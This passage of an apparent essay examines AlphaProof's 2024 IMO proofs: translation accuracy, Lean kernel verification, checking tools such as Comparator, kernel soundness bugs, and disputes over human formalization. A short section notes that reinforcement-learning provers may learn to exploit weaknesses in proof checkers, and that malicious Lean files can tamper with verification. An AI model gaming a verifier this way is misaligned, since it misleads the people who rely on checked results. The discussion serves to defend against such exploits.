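| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

These rules would be useful even in a collection with no translation errors, because AlphaProof gains little from repeating problems it has mastered. They also deal with the most common errors. The version without the bound would disappear after one disproof, and the version with 2 in place of 24 would become very rare once AlphaProof had proved it twelve times in a row.

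### What the errors could cost

The worst translations for training were those that AlphaProof could neither prove nor disprove, because its network learned only from successful proofs and disproofs. One example is the claim that two separately defined infinite types are equal, which DeepMind took care to prevent in P1. A new statement had a budget of 250 simulations, each of which followed one branch of the search and tried new tactics at the end of it. Each recent failure raised the budget by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000 simulations. At that rate, eight failures in a row used about 3,700 simulations, and AlphaProof still tried the statement occasionally afterwards.

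AlphaProof may also have learned an unhelpful habit from mistranslated problems. Training rewarded short proofs by subtracting a point for every tactic. When a statement's assumptions contradict each other, the shortest proof is usually to derive the contradiction and ignore the conclusion. A prover trained on many such statements could learn to look for contradictions in the assumptions first. Correctly stated contest problems have no such contradictions, so the habit would waste some time but could not produce a false proof.

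A skewed mix of problems is harder to detect. If the model translates algebra well and combinatorics badly, many of its formal versions of combinatorics problems will be false, trivial or about something else. AlphaProof then gets less practice at real combinatorics, even if the English collection contains plenty of it.

AlphaProof's results are consistent with this. On DeepMind's collection of past IMO problems, which experts had translated into Lean, AlphaProof solved 72.6% of the algebra and 75.7% of the number theory with its largest computing budget, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics. At the contest it solved neither combinatorics problem. Poor translations of the training problems could explain the gap, but so could the difficulty of writing combinatorial arguments in Lean. The published results do not separate the two.

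Training can tolerate these errors because a proof only has to match the Lean statement, but a contest proof is supposed to solve the problem on the paper. A Lean-checked proof that p² − 1 is even does not show that p² − 1 is a multiple of 24. Having many translations also stops being an advantage in a contest. If one of 80 versions is faithful, AlphaProof can practise on the real problem without anyone knowing which version that is. An examiner has to know, and cannot just accept whichever version AlphaProof proves, because the easiest one to prove may well be the one that lost part of the problem.

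### How often the model was right

DeepMind regularly compared two versions of the model on 50 IMO problems and 50 problems from the Putnam, the American undergraduate contest. The IMO problems came from even-numbered years between 2000 and 2022. Each version submitted one translation per problem, and a panel of about three Lean experts at DeepMind judged whether each translation was correct and which of the two they preferred.

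Before the 2024 contest, the model translated 60% of the IMO problems correctly. The rate was 81.3% in algebra, 76.9% in number theory and 33.3% in combinatorics, which matches 13 of 16, 10 of 13 and 7 of 21 problems, or 30 of 50 overall. One more correct translation in combinatorics would have raised its rate by almost five percentage points, but the gap between it and the other subjects is too large for one or two problems to explain. On the Putnam problems, the overall rate was 64%, with 72.7% in number theory, 61.9% in algebra and 54.6% in geometry.

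The 60% is not the chance that a single attempt by the language model was right. Each submission was the outcome of a selection procedure that Hubert and colleagues describe by naming its parts:

- Syntax checking removes anything Lean does not accept as well formed.
- Majority voting favours a translation that the model produces repeatedly over one that appears once.
- Cycle consistency is a form of back-translation.
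- Quick attempts by AlphaProof to prove or disprove the statement provide another warning, because a contest problem should not be false and a hard one should not have an instant proof.

These filters can still miss errors. If a model misreads a phrase the same way every time, the vote will select that misreading, and back-translation can hide truncated subtraction. A version of P2 without N would probably pass the quick test if AlphaProof needed more than a few moments to find its proof. The panel still rejected two in five of the IMO translations after all this filtering.

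The judges were DeepMind's own experts. The problems had also been public for years, so Gemini may have been trained on discussions of them or even on other people's Lean versions. A contest with new problems was a better test in this respect.

### The side test in 2024

DeepMind ran the model on the 2024 problems as a side experiment while the experts translated them. Hubert and colleagues report in one sentence that it successfully formalized P1, P2 and P6, the three problems AlphaProof went on to solve. They mention no success with P3 or P5.

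This agrees well with the earlier test. P1 and P6 are algebra and P2 is number theory. If the problems are independent, the earlier rates give the model about an even chance of translating all three correctly, and about a 6% chance of translating all five, including the two in combinatorics.

The translation of P6 is the most impressive of the three, because the problem contains a newly invented word, a "smallest possible" and a count that could be infinite. A translation that used `ncard` and left out `.Finite` would have looked almost the same. The paper's single sentence on the translations does not state how many attempts the model made, who judged its output, or whether it left the answers blank. Whether it left them blank matters because the statements it was trained on already contained answers. If the model had written an answer into P1, it would have done part of the answer generator's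 task.

The proofs DeepMind published are of statements written by experts. If the model's outputs were as good as the paper says, nobody had to write those three statements by hand, and AlphaProof might have reached the same score starting from the model's versions. However, a small difference in wording can change how hard a proof is to find.

If the model had replaced the human translators, DeepMind would still have needed people who could read Lean, to check the translations instead of writing them. Some of the model's translations were wrong, and Lean would have accepted them along with the correct ones. Without expert versions for comparison, someone would have had to work out that only the translations of P1, P2 and P6 were right. A failure to prove the model's versions of P3 and P5 would not have shown that they were wrong, because AlphaProof also failed to prove the correct versions.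 A faulty translation of P3 could even have improved AlphaProof's apparent result by making the problem easy enough to prove.

The model correctly translated only the three problems that AlphaProof solved, which may not be a coincidence. AlphaProof had trained almost entirely on this model's output, so its most accurate practice problems were in the subjects the model translated best. Three successes are too few to distinguish this explanation from the simpler one that combinatorics is hard for both systems.

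### Translation models since 2024

Reported figures for more recent systems are higher, but the evaluations usually allow several attempts and use a language model as the judge. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Sage*, describe a Huawei system that divides the translation among four language-model agents and then corrects the draft. In each round, the corrector receives Lean's error messages and a critique of how the draft differs from the English. The researchers tested the system on 175 IMO problems that the Lean community had not yet formalized. For 87.4% of them, at least one of four attempts passed Lean and got the judge's approval, compared with 19.4% for Goedel-Formalizer-V2, an earlier model trained specifically for translation. The judge, Gemma4-31B, voted four times on each translation and had to approve it every time.

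The 60% and 87.4% figures can't be compared directly, because DeepMind counted one submission per problem, people judged it, and the problems were different. In another test, on 300 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, Sage's success rate rose from 50.3% with one attempt to 73.3% with four.

The standard of faithfulness differs too. Nearly all the Omni-MATH problems ask for an answer, and when Sage has no solution to work from, it normally translates the problem into a claim that an object with the required property exists. For a problem like P1, such a claim is trivial to prove. Hirtz and colleagues recognize this danger and try to restrict the form of the answer, but use a plain existence claim where they can't. They avoid including answers because models tend to guess them. When one model did the whole translation in a single step, 70.9% of its translations contained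 an answer it had not been given, compared with 2.7% for Sage.

Combinatorics is still difficult for translation models, and advanced algebra can be harder. *MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared specialized translation models on six collections of problems, with eight attempts per problem. The table shows four of the models on three collections: FormalMATH-Lite (competition-style problems), CombiBench (combinatorics) and FATE-X (advanced algebra). The first percentage in each pair is for translations that passed Lean, and the second is for those that also passed a check of consistency with the English.

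| Model | FormalMATH-Lite | CombiBench | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B | 99.3 / 76.2 | 95 / 16 | 28 / 5 |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 99.1 / 94.6 | 91 / 49 | 29 / 13 |
| ReForm-32B | 99.1 / 95.5 | 93 / 55 | 39 / 25 |
| MathForm-8B | 100 / 95.1 | 93 / 47 | 54 / 37 |

On CombiBench, Kimina's model produced output that Lean accepted for 95% of the problems, but a consistent translation for only 16%. It ranked first of the four models by Lean's acceptance alone. ReForm had the highest rate of consistent translations on this collection, 55%, but needed eight attempts per problem. These models are small by current standards, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the strongest general models may do better.

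Pu and colleagues used two language models to judge consistency when they built MathForm, one to check the training examples and another to supply the reward for further training. DeepMind used proofs of equivalence instead. A language model can judge a problem that has no expert translation, so it can cover far more mathematics, but it can also approve a wrong statement. A translator trained on its judgments may learn to produce errors that this kind of judge overlooks.

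*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, a 2026 paper about translating whole proofs, checked its language-model judge with a second model, fixed tests and manual inspection, and still lists more human annotation as needed. The source statement can also be faulty. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) flags 18 of 227 statements from university textbooks as false as written or missing context. A faithful translation of a false statement is also false, so a filter that discards whatever a prover can refute would reject it. That filter suits contest problems, which organisers have checked, better than textbook statements.

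People still usually give final approval to translations used to test provers. *MathAdv* (2026) describes unaided language-model translation as "highly unreliable" even at producing Lean that compiles. In its procedure, a language model drafts each statement, a second model and a human expert compare the draft with the English, and another expert approves the final version. Liu and colleagues note that researchers use machine-translated collections more for training than for evaluation, because nobody can guarantee that the statements are faithful.

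Experts also made mistakes when they wrote the original statements in miniF2F and FIMO. Liu and colleagues had two people independently annotate each problem, and repaired about 15 errors among the 244 problems in miniF2F and about 20 among the 149 in FIMO.

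## What the Lean kernel checked

Lean's kernel took the formal statements of P1, P2 and P6 as given and checked only whether AlphaProof's proofs proved them, a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the proofs.

### Statements as types, proofs as terms

In Lean, as in most programming languages, every value has a type. The number 5 can have the type ℕ, and the floor function on the real numbers has the type ℝ → ℤ, because it takes a real number and returns an integer. Lean also treats each mathematical statement as a type, whose values are the proofs of that statement. Proving a theorem therefore means constructing a term (an expression in Lean's core language) whose type is the theorem.

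A proof of `P ∧ Q` is a pair consisting of a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of `P → Q` is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. So a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", the example Hubert and colleagues use, is a function that takes a pair and swaps its two parts:

```lean
theorem swap_and : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun P Q h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The kernel works out the type of this term piece by piece. The input `h` has type `P ∧ Q`, so `h.right` is a proof of Q and `h.left` is a proof of P. `And.intro` combines proofs of any propositions A and B into a proof of `A ∧ B`, so here it gives a proof of `Q ∧ P`. The whole function therefore has type `∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P`, which is the theorem, so the kernel accepts it. If `h.left` and `h.right` were swapped, the result would have type `P ∧ Q`, and the kernel would reject the proof.

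The two types can be written differently as long as they are equal by definition. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online guide, lists the kernel's core operations as inferring types, reducing expressions by computation, and deciding whether two expressions are equal by definition. For example, the kernel accepts `rfl` as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 because both sides reduce to the same number.

A tactic such as `omega` can be a complicated program, but it only contributes a piece of a proof term. If a bug makes that piece faulty, the kernel rejects the result. The kernel also rejects faulty terms produced by the tactics that AlphaProof's neural network chose, and it does this without any information about how the network works or why it chose a step.

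### Why the induction on 12 did no harm

The proof of P2 starts with an induction on the number 12. Normally, a proof by induction establishes a claim for 0, shows that the claim for n implies the claim for n + 1, and concludes that it holds for every natural number. As Floris van Doorn noticed in the discussion that Wieser started, AlphaProof used induction on a claim that doesn't depend on the number. It solved the whole problem in the case for 0. The other case was trivial because the statement to be proved was identical to the assumption.

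With C standing for the claim, the structure is this:

```lean
theorem padded (C : Prop) (proof : C) : C :=
  Nat.rec (motive := fun _ => C) proof (fun _ ih => ih) 12
```

`Nat.rec` is Lean's principle of induction, and the `motive` is the claim to be proved for each number, here always C. The term `proof` proves the case for 0, and `fun _ ih => ih` proves the induction step by returning the induction hypothesis unchanged. The kernel infers type C for the whole expression, just as it does for `proof` alone.

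Some of the oddities van Doorn found never reach the kernel. In the proof of P6, AlphaProof wrote `(u<|@@↑(( (-a ))))` where a person would write `u (-a)`. The extra symbols have no effect here because Lean turns either version into a term that applies u to −a.

AlphaProof's training penalized extra tactics, but its search stops at the first complete proof, which may not be the shortest. In August 2024, David Renshaw published a video that walks through a heavily cleaned-up version of the P2 proof.

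### From the search to the final run

AlphaProof built its proofs one tactic at a time, and DeepMind modified Lean so that the search could test unfinished proofs. Two of the modifications rely on private axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof.

The axiom `internalSorry` temporarily fills the parts of a proof that AlphaProof has not reached. Suppose a tactic splits the goal `P ∧ Q` into P and Q. The search makes two copies, one where the axiom stands in for the proof of Q and only P remains, and another where it stands in for the proof of P and only Q remains. AlphaProof can then treat P and Q as separate problems. The axiom also lets Lean check that a new tactic has produced something of the right type while the rest of the proof is still missing.

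The axiom `internal_true_if_false` switches the search from proving a statement to disproving it. Under this axiom, a statement is true if it leads to a contradiction. This is mathematically absurd, because it makes every false statement true, but the search uses it only for bookkeeping. For example, if the goal is "the solutions to P1 are all the integers", the axiom replaces it with its negation. Once AlphaProof proves the negation, no goals remain and the search stops.

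DeepMind also changed Lean to make it faster and more stable. It limited how long each tactic could run, capped the size of whole numbers, and compiled frequently used tactics to C, which made some of them six times faster. The cap on whole numbers is the change most likely to affect correctness, because the kernel has optional built-in arithmetic for natural numbers, and a mistake there could let a false calculation through.

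A final run removed the need to trust any of these modifications. For every proof or disproof that AlphaProof found, DeepMind put the complete theorem statement and the proof into a Lean file and ran the standard Lean command-line program on it. A separate command checked that the proof used only Lean's three usual axioms:

- Propositional extensionality makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
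- Choice selects an element from any type that has one.
- The soundness of quotients makes related elements equal when Lean forms a new type by grouping elements together. Mathlib constructs the real numbers this way, from sequences of rationals.

Standard Lean rechecks the proof from its text. If the search had left Q unproved after splitting `P ∧ Q`, Lean would report an unfinished goal, and if the proof still depended on a private axiom, the axiom check would reject it. Standard Lean also repeats every calculation with its own arithmetic. A fault in the modified version could slow AlphaProof down or make it miss a proof, but a bad proof would still have to pass a check that the fault did not affect. A disproof that relies on `internal_true_if_false` would fail the axiom check, so DeepMind presumably stated the negation as the theorem in the files containing disproofs.

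The limit of three axioms also excludes proofs by native evaluation, in which Lean runs a calculation as compiled code and accepts the answer through an additional axiom. This can be much faster than calculating in the kernel, but the proof then depends on Lean's compiler being correct. Myers would exclude such proofs too, partly because external checkers cannot verify them.

### What the final run left to trust

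Anyone who relies on the final run still has to trust the kernel. Lean's logic must be consistent, and the program that implements it must not accept an invalid term. The compiler, operating system and hardware on which the kernel runs must also work correctly, though getting the same result on another machine makes a hardware fault an unlikely explanation for it.

Lean's elaborator turns Lean text into the type that the kernel checks, and it adds much that the text doesn't show. In P1's `⌊i * α⌋`, i is a natural number and α is real, so the elaborator inserts a conversion of i to a real number and selects multiplication of reals. If code earlier in the file changed the meaning of `*`, the same text would state a different theorem.

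A reader also needs to check the definitions in the statement. If somebody redefined `IsLeast` to mean only that a number belongs to a set, DeepMind's statement of P6 would look the same, but the solver would no longer have to rule out 1. The kernel would accept the new definition because it only checks that definitions are well formed.

The proofs use far more of Mathlib than the statements do, but the material used only in the proofs does not require the same trust, because the kernel has also checked the library's theorems. A badly chosen definition that appears only in a proof may confuse a reader, but it cannot change the theorem the proof establishes.

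### Comparing a proof with a separate statement

DeepMind's final run used one file for the statement and the proof. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a page in the official Lean Language Reference, says this is enough for everyday work. But it recommends stronger checks for proofs that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and these may interfere with how Lean reads the statement or records the result.

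If training rewards whatever Lean accepts, an AI system may learn to exploit a weakness in the checking without intending to deceive anyone. Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, was particularly worried about "subtle hacks" in proofs from systems trained by reinforcement learning. AlphaProof was trained this way, but it could only propose tactics to prove a statement that people had already written. This gave it much less room for such hacks than a system that writes whole files.

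The manual describes four levels of checking.

| Check | What it establishes | What it still leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lean run | The kernel accepted a proof of the theorem | The imported files and their axioms, and how Lean read the statement |
| List of axioms | The proof has no unfinished parts and uses no extra axioms | The honesty of the imported files, and how Lean read the statement |
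| lean4checker | The stored proofs pass when the kernel checks them again | How Lean read the statement |
| Comparator | The proved statement matches one in a separate file | The separate file, the kernel, and Comparator with its sandbox |

DeepMind's final run, as Hubert and colleagues describe it, corresponds to the first two levels. Comparator did not exist in 2024. In May 2025, according to the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute called for a secure tool that would compare a proof with a reference statement. He wanted developers to treat any wrongly accepted proof as seriously as a kernel bug. That July, Myers noted that validating a formal solution was still less convenient than it could be.

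Henrik Böving described his design for such a tool in October 2025, while developing it at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. SafeVerify, an earlier community tool, already compared submissions with a reference file, but Böving wanted stronger protection against hostile ones. Rute's *Does anyone use Comparator?* (2025) still described Böving's tool as a beta version at best that December. The manual now calls it the gold standard, for high-risk cases such as competitions with large prizes.

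The organiser writes the statement in a trusted file, and the solver submits another file with the same statement and a proof. According to its documentation, *Comparator* processes the submission in a sandbox, which restricts what the submitted code can do to the rest of the computer. It then exports the resulting terms and checks that the statement and every definition it uses are the same in both files. It also checks the axioms and runs the kernel on the exported proof. A submission that redefined `IsLeast` would fail because its definition would differ from the one the trusted statement uses.

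Böving reported that checking one recent proof took about 20 seconds on a single processor core. That is fast enough for a final check, but probably too slow for training, where a system may need to check a huge number of attempts. *Lean Eval*, a public benchmark, counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the solution. When the solver must also supply the answer, Comparator's documentation requires a further check, possibly by a person, that the answer is legitimate.

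The tool's check is only as reliable as the trusted file, and Rute expected that file to contain mistakes in many cases. For theorems that are easy to state, he suggested independently writing the statement again and using the existing proof to prove the new version. This would work well for P6. Someone could put Myers's statement in the trusted file and submit AlphaProof's proof with a short argument that DeepMind's version implies his. A reader would then only have to compare Myers's wording with the contest paper.

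### Bugs in the kernel

Every level of checking relies on a kernel, and people have found serious bugs in Lean's. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug, a fault that can make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, and the bug did not affect Comparator.

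Another bug emerged within days, and this one did affect Comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem. It had no unfinished parts, but it was invalid because it exploited a fault in how the kernel handled certain complex data types. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post that quotes an account of the incident, says that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False` on 28 July. The developers pushed a fix an hour after his report.

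One defence is to check proofs with a second, independently written kernel. Comparator can use nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, alongside the official one, so that a bad proof has to get past both. Nanoda did not have the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", but The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) reports that it had a different bug, since fixed. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs. Later release notes in the Lean Language Reference describe another bug for which both kernels accepted the same bogus proof.

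The developers believe that lean4lean, another checker, did not have this further bug. That is a little surprising, because Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean is derived directly from the official kernel's code and probably shares some of its bugs. Nanoda is the more independent of the two, but it was the one that accepted the bogus proof. Using different code makes a shared mistake less likely but does not rule it out.

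Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, also tried to prove that a kernel is correct. Because he wrote the lean4lean checker in Lean, he could prove theorems about it, and he reported a correctness proof for parts of it. The Lean Kernel Arena now runs many checkers, including kernels written in Haskell and C#, on a shared set of tests. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes to check all of Mathlib, lean4lean about 40 and nanoda 16, and all three accept it.

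These bugs are a poor explanation for AlphaProof's success. A proof of `False` can prove any theorem, so if AlphaProof could have used such a bug, it would have proved or disproved every training problem in a few steps. But Hubert and colleagues report that some training problems remained undecided, and AlphaProof failed on P3 and P5. The official solutions and Myers's own Lean proofs also show that the theorems it proved are true. At worst, a bug could have caused the kernel to accept an incomplete proof of a true theorem.

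Anyone can recheck the published proofs without DeepMind's help. Lean and Mathlib change often, so a proof from July 2024 may not compile with current versions. The simplest method is to install versions from that time, although their kernel may contain bugs that developers have since fixed. Using a current kernel may require updating the proof first, but the kernel will catch any mistake introduced by the update.

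### Who found the proof, and how

The kernel's result doesn't show who wrote a proof. Lean ignores the explanatory comments that experts added to AlphaProof's proofs. If those experts had also rewritten a step, the kernel would have checked the new step in the same way and left no record of the change. A kernel would also check Renshaw's tidied version of P2 like any other proof, though it intentionally included human help.

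The best public evidence that AlphaProof wrote the proofs itself is their style. A person who knew enough Lean to prove P6 would be unlikely to write `(u<|@@↑(( (-a ))))`. When the proofs appeared, Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, took the strange syntax as a sign that AlphaProof had learned more from practising against Lean than from reading human proofs. The style is reasonable evidence of where the proofs came from, but it can be imitated, and it doesn't show whether a person intervened during the search.

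The check also does not show how long AlphaProof took. The figure of two to three days per problem comes from Hubert and colleagues. Public dates show only that DeepMind announced its solutions on 25 July, eight days after the second day of the contest.

The kernel also cannot detect whether a system saw a solution during training. Hubert and colleagues say that they excluded all Lean code from the first stage of AlphaProof's training and removed problems too similar to their test sets from the material for translation. They acknowledge that the general text may have included discussions of older olympiad problems. This matters less for the 2024 contest, because its problems were new and DeepMind had halted the main training before their release. But outsiders cannot confirm from the proofs that DeepMind kept to this procedure. Without access to the frozen system, its training data or the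 records of its runs, they have to rely on DeepMind's account.

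## The judges' marks and the dispute over human translation

Lean's kernel only accepts or rejects a proof, but the Olympiad gives each solution between 0 and 7 points, so DeepMind had agreed before the contest that Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers would score its systems' solutions. Gowers has an IMO gold medal and a Fields Medal, and Myers has two IMO gold medals. They gave full marks to AlphaProof's three proofs and to AlphaGeometry 2's solution of P4.

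Gowers and Myers marked the solutions under an agreement with Google DeepMind, so the 28 points were not an official IMO score. The organisers supplied the problems, and the company thanked two members of the IMO Board for their support. At the Olympiad itself, officials called coordinators mark the students' scripts. Team leaders argue for extra points, and the coordinators try to hold every script to the same standard.

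### What the judges examined

Hubert and colleagues report that the kernel verified AlphaProof's solutions before Gowers and Myers judged "these formal proofs" by the official rules for awarding points. Hubert and colleagues do not say which documents the judges read, or whether they compared each Lean statement with the contest paper.

The marks imply that the judges compared DeepMind's statement with the problem on the paper. The Olympiad awards points for solving the problem as set, so a correct proof of an easier theorem would not deserve seven points. By giving P6 full marks, the judges accepted that DeepMind's statement required everything the paper required, that 2 was a proper answer, and that the proof was complete, which was the only one of the three that the kernel had already settled.

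Myers was unusually well placed to judge the statements because he had chaired the committee that selected the problems and had written and proved his own Lean versions of P1 and P6 before the contest. He would have been more likely than most people to notice if DeepMind had left `.Finite` out of P6. He posted several times in the forum discussion Wieser started, but did not describe a line-by-line comparison there.

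Experts also translated the proofs from Lean back into ordinary language, so the judges may have read them in that form. The translation could make a proof easier to follow, but it couldn't hide a gap in the original, because the kernel had found none.

Much of the work in marking a student's script is finding gaps. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a forum post about the 2025 contest, explains that a clean solution along expected lines is quick to mark. If a proof is messy and unusual, somebody has to work through it, decide how large any gap is and settle how many points to deduct. AlphaProof's proofs were very messy, but the judges did not need to search them for gaps.

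Floris van Doorn wondered in Wieser's discussion whether a contestant would get full marks for a proof that began with a pointless induction on the number 12, as AlphaProof's solution of P2 did. He thought so, because IMO markers forgive superfluous or even wrong remarks as long as the correct argument is also there.

The judges' marks left the system one point short of a gold medal. *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025) invited predictions about how AI systems would do at the next contest, and in the replies Ralph Furman called the 2024 result morally a gold. He argued that any student who solved P1, P2, P4 and P6 would have picked up at least one point on the other two problems. Myers disagreed, writing that although team leaders are good at finding things in a script that vaguely resemble something in the mark scheme, coordinators are good at turning such claims down. He added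 that partial credit on Problems 3 and 6 is generally hard to get.

Furman also assumes there is a written answer to mark. A student who fails to solve P5 can still hand in some observations about the snail. When AlphaProof fails, it leaves many abandoned search branches, and no part of the system selects the promising ones and presents them as progress.

### The case that translation leaves the result intact

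The main complaint about the 2024 result is that people had done part of the work before AlphaProof received the problems. In response, Hubert and colleagues report that the judges, when consulted, cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formally stated problems, and less about whether it could translate them under competition conditions. They also compare the Lean statements to the translated papers given to contestants who need them. In a post on X on the day of the announcement, Gowers listed the manual translation as a qualification, but argued that the program had done the essential mathematics and that people had done only the formalization.

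The judges' preference is a good reason for the test's design. If DeepMind had relied on a model that mistranslated two problems in five, AlphaProof might have failed because it was given a false statement, or scored seven points on one that was too easy. Either result would have been poor evidence of its ability to prove things. Because experts translated the problems, a failure on P3 can be attributed to not finding a proof rather than to a bad translation.

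However, the judges could only decide what the test would measure, and it still differed from the contest, where silver medallists read the problems as well as solving them. The comparison with medallists therefore covers only part of what the students did, even if it is the harder part.

The comparison with translated papers is weaker. Someone translating P6 into French can write "at most c different rational numbers" just as precisely in French, and the student still has to work out that this rules out infinitely many values. DeepMind's experts had to add a separate clause about finiteness, so the formal version is more explicit than the paper. AlphaProof's developers also had experts who knew the system write its statements, while contestants have no say in the wording of their paper.

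Lean also made the contest harder for AlphaProof in one respect. A student can write that a step is clear and lose no points if it is, but AlphaProof had to supply enough detail for Lean's kernel to check the proof, including conversions between integers and real numbers that no student would mention. This extra work can be considerable in combinatorics, and Scientific American suggested in 2024 that the difficulty of expressing combinatorics problems in Lean might explain why AlphaProof failed on P3 and P5.

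Gowers's argument is the strongest of these, but it has to be checked problem by problem. The contest paper gives the conditions in P1 and P2 in symbols and defines the one new word in P6, so the translator had to avoid mistakes but did not have to discover anything. The finished statements contain no hint that ab + 1 matters in P2, or that a function such as 2⌊x⌋ − x works in P6.

By contrast, the experts had not managed to state P5 in Lean by the end of the first day, although contestants had only four and a half hours to solve it and two other problems. The contest probably doesn't test most of what the experts found difficult. Students immediately understand what it means for Turbo to have a plan that works wherever the monsters are. They struggle to find one that needs only three attempts, and a Lean definition of a strategy doesn't help much with that.

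Still, a translation can include steps towards a solution. The first problem of the 2025 contest is about lines in the plane that must together pass through every point of a triangular grid. In a discussion of that year's formal statements, Furman wondered whether a version about natural numbers, or one that was finite from the start, would be easier for a prover than one about lines in the plane. There are infinitely many such lines, but only finitely many sets of grid points that a line can pass through. A translator who wrote the problem in terms of those sets would have reduced it to a finite problem for the solver.

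Nothing comparable happened in P1, P2 or P6, so the objection is weak against the points AlphaProof scored. It would have been stronger if AlphaProof had solved P5, because readers would have had to ask how much the chosen definition of a strategy had helped.

In a side experiment, DeepMind's translation model produced correct versions of the same three problems. This further weakens the objection, although AlphaProof worked from the experts' versions.

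According to DeepMind's page of solutions, people formalized the problems by hand, while the agent both generated the answers and wrote them in Lean. Oktai Tatanov quoted that passage in the same discussion of the 2025 statements, which Myers (2025) had opened with *IMO 2025 problem statements*. Jason Rute replied that AlphaProof had set a standard by finding its own answers, and that people would be quick to criticize a later system that did not.

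### Buzzard's objections

Kevin Buzzard first responded three minutes after Wieser announced the result, asking with a smile whether anyone can claim a silver medal after taking three days over a problem. He said the students would also have solved far more in that time. Wieser answered that medalists probably also had to be human and under 20, while Google was 25. Buzzard also congratulated the team and said the result "hammers" the state of the art.

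He doubted the medal because of the time, but he accepted the proofs once he was satisfied that the system had found the answers itself. He did not object in that discussion to people having written the statements.

Gowers had made the same point about the time. He added that the result was well beyond what earlier automatic provers could do, and that the times would probably come down.

By June 2025, Buzzard was more worried about translation. In the discussion that Jiang started, Buzzard pointed out that AI teams can choose how to formalize a question, and may try several versions until the machine makes progress on one. He added that all this happens in private, although science is supposed to be reproducible. He had written to the organisers of the 2025 Olympiad to suggest an official Lean translation, but they had not replied. Another participant, Justin Asher, agreed that the choice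 of formalization can improve a model's performance and wanted to remove people from the process altogether.

Buzzard's worry also applies to 2024. Hubert and colleagues do not say whether the experts tried more than one wording of P1, P2 or P6. If they did, and gave AlphaProof the version that suited it best, the proof would still solve the original problem as long as that version was faithful. But AlphaProof would have had an advantage, like a student who could choose among several translations of the exam.

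That advantage was probably smaller for AlphaProof than for most provers. Some of the variants it trained on during test-time reinforcement learning came from a program that systematically altered the assumptions or the goal. Training on so many altered versions should make a system depend less on the exact wording it starts with. DeepMind has not published an experiment that measures this for the contest problems.

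Gowers and Buzzard disagreed more about what the result meant for research. The New York Times quoted Gowers as saying that if DeepMind's system could solve some hard IMO problems, a useful research tool was probably not far away. Buzzard was more pessimistic because a small list of techniques is enough to solve every IMO problem, and research can take months or years.

He suggested that their fields might explain the difference. Gowers had recently helped prove a conjecture whose statement Lean can easily express. In Buzzard's area of number theory, Lean was far from being able to express even the statements of the interesting theorems, because Mathlib did not yet have the definitions. Human translation was a modest contribution to P1, but writing the statement of one of those number theory theorems could be a large project before any prover started work.

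When the *Nature* paper appeared in November 2025, Science Media Centre Spain collected reactions from researchers who had not worked on AlphaProof. Ramón López de Mántaras, a pioneer of AI research in Spain, called it an excellent result but stressed that the problems need considerable human expertise to formalize and that the system needs enormous computing power. He also mentioned the cost of AlphaProof's specialized training. Hubert and colleagues concede that training on such a scale is probably beyond most academic research groups.

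Marta Macho-Stadler, a mathematician at the University of the Basque Country, stressed that the system had taken two or three days, much longer than a human participant could have taken, according to Science Media Centre Spain. She expected it to become faster and handle a wider range of problems soon. Neither researcher disputed the proofs.

### What later entries left to people

DeepMind's 2024 announcement already mentioned an experimental system, built on Gemini, that reasoned in ordinary language and didn't need the problems translated into a formal one. The company tried it on that year's contest and reported that the results "showed great promise", but gave no score. Because the system didn't use Lean, people had to read its arguments, and DeepMind thanked eleven people, among them Evan Chen, for helping to evaluate the quality of its work.

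A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores with systems that worked in ordinary language. Each claimed complete solutions to five of the six problems, for 35 points, exactly the gold threshold that year. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, OpenAI said its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access. Google DeepMind also reported keeping to the contest's time limit. These entries therefore avoided the two main complaints about AlphaProof, which were the human translation and the days of computing.

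They depended much more on the people who marked them. IMO coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI said that three former IMO medallists had marked its proofs. Myers, who was at the contest, wrote that he did not think OpenAI was among the companies that had agreed to cooperate with the IMO, or that any of the 91 coordinators there had assessed its work. Before the contest, he had argued that a proper comparison with students requires the same mark schemes, which are not public, and coordinators who have already marked the students' attempts at the same problems.

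OpenAI published its proofs, but readers disagreed about how clear they were. Jiang found the terse style quite clear mathematically, although he had not checked the proofs. Another participant in his discussion couldn't understand them and concluded that the score would depend on how charitable the marker was. When a proof is written in Lean, a marker can be charitable only in judging the statement and the answer.

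People can also help a system that works in ordinary language through the prompt, the instructions that accompany the problem. In the post, the coordinator warns that a small addition could make a problem much easier. For example, the coordinator would call it cheating if the prompt for the fourth problem of 2025 contained the number 6 anywhere. A helpful prompt is comparable to a helpful formal statement, and to check for either, an outsider has to see the exact text that the system received.

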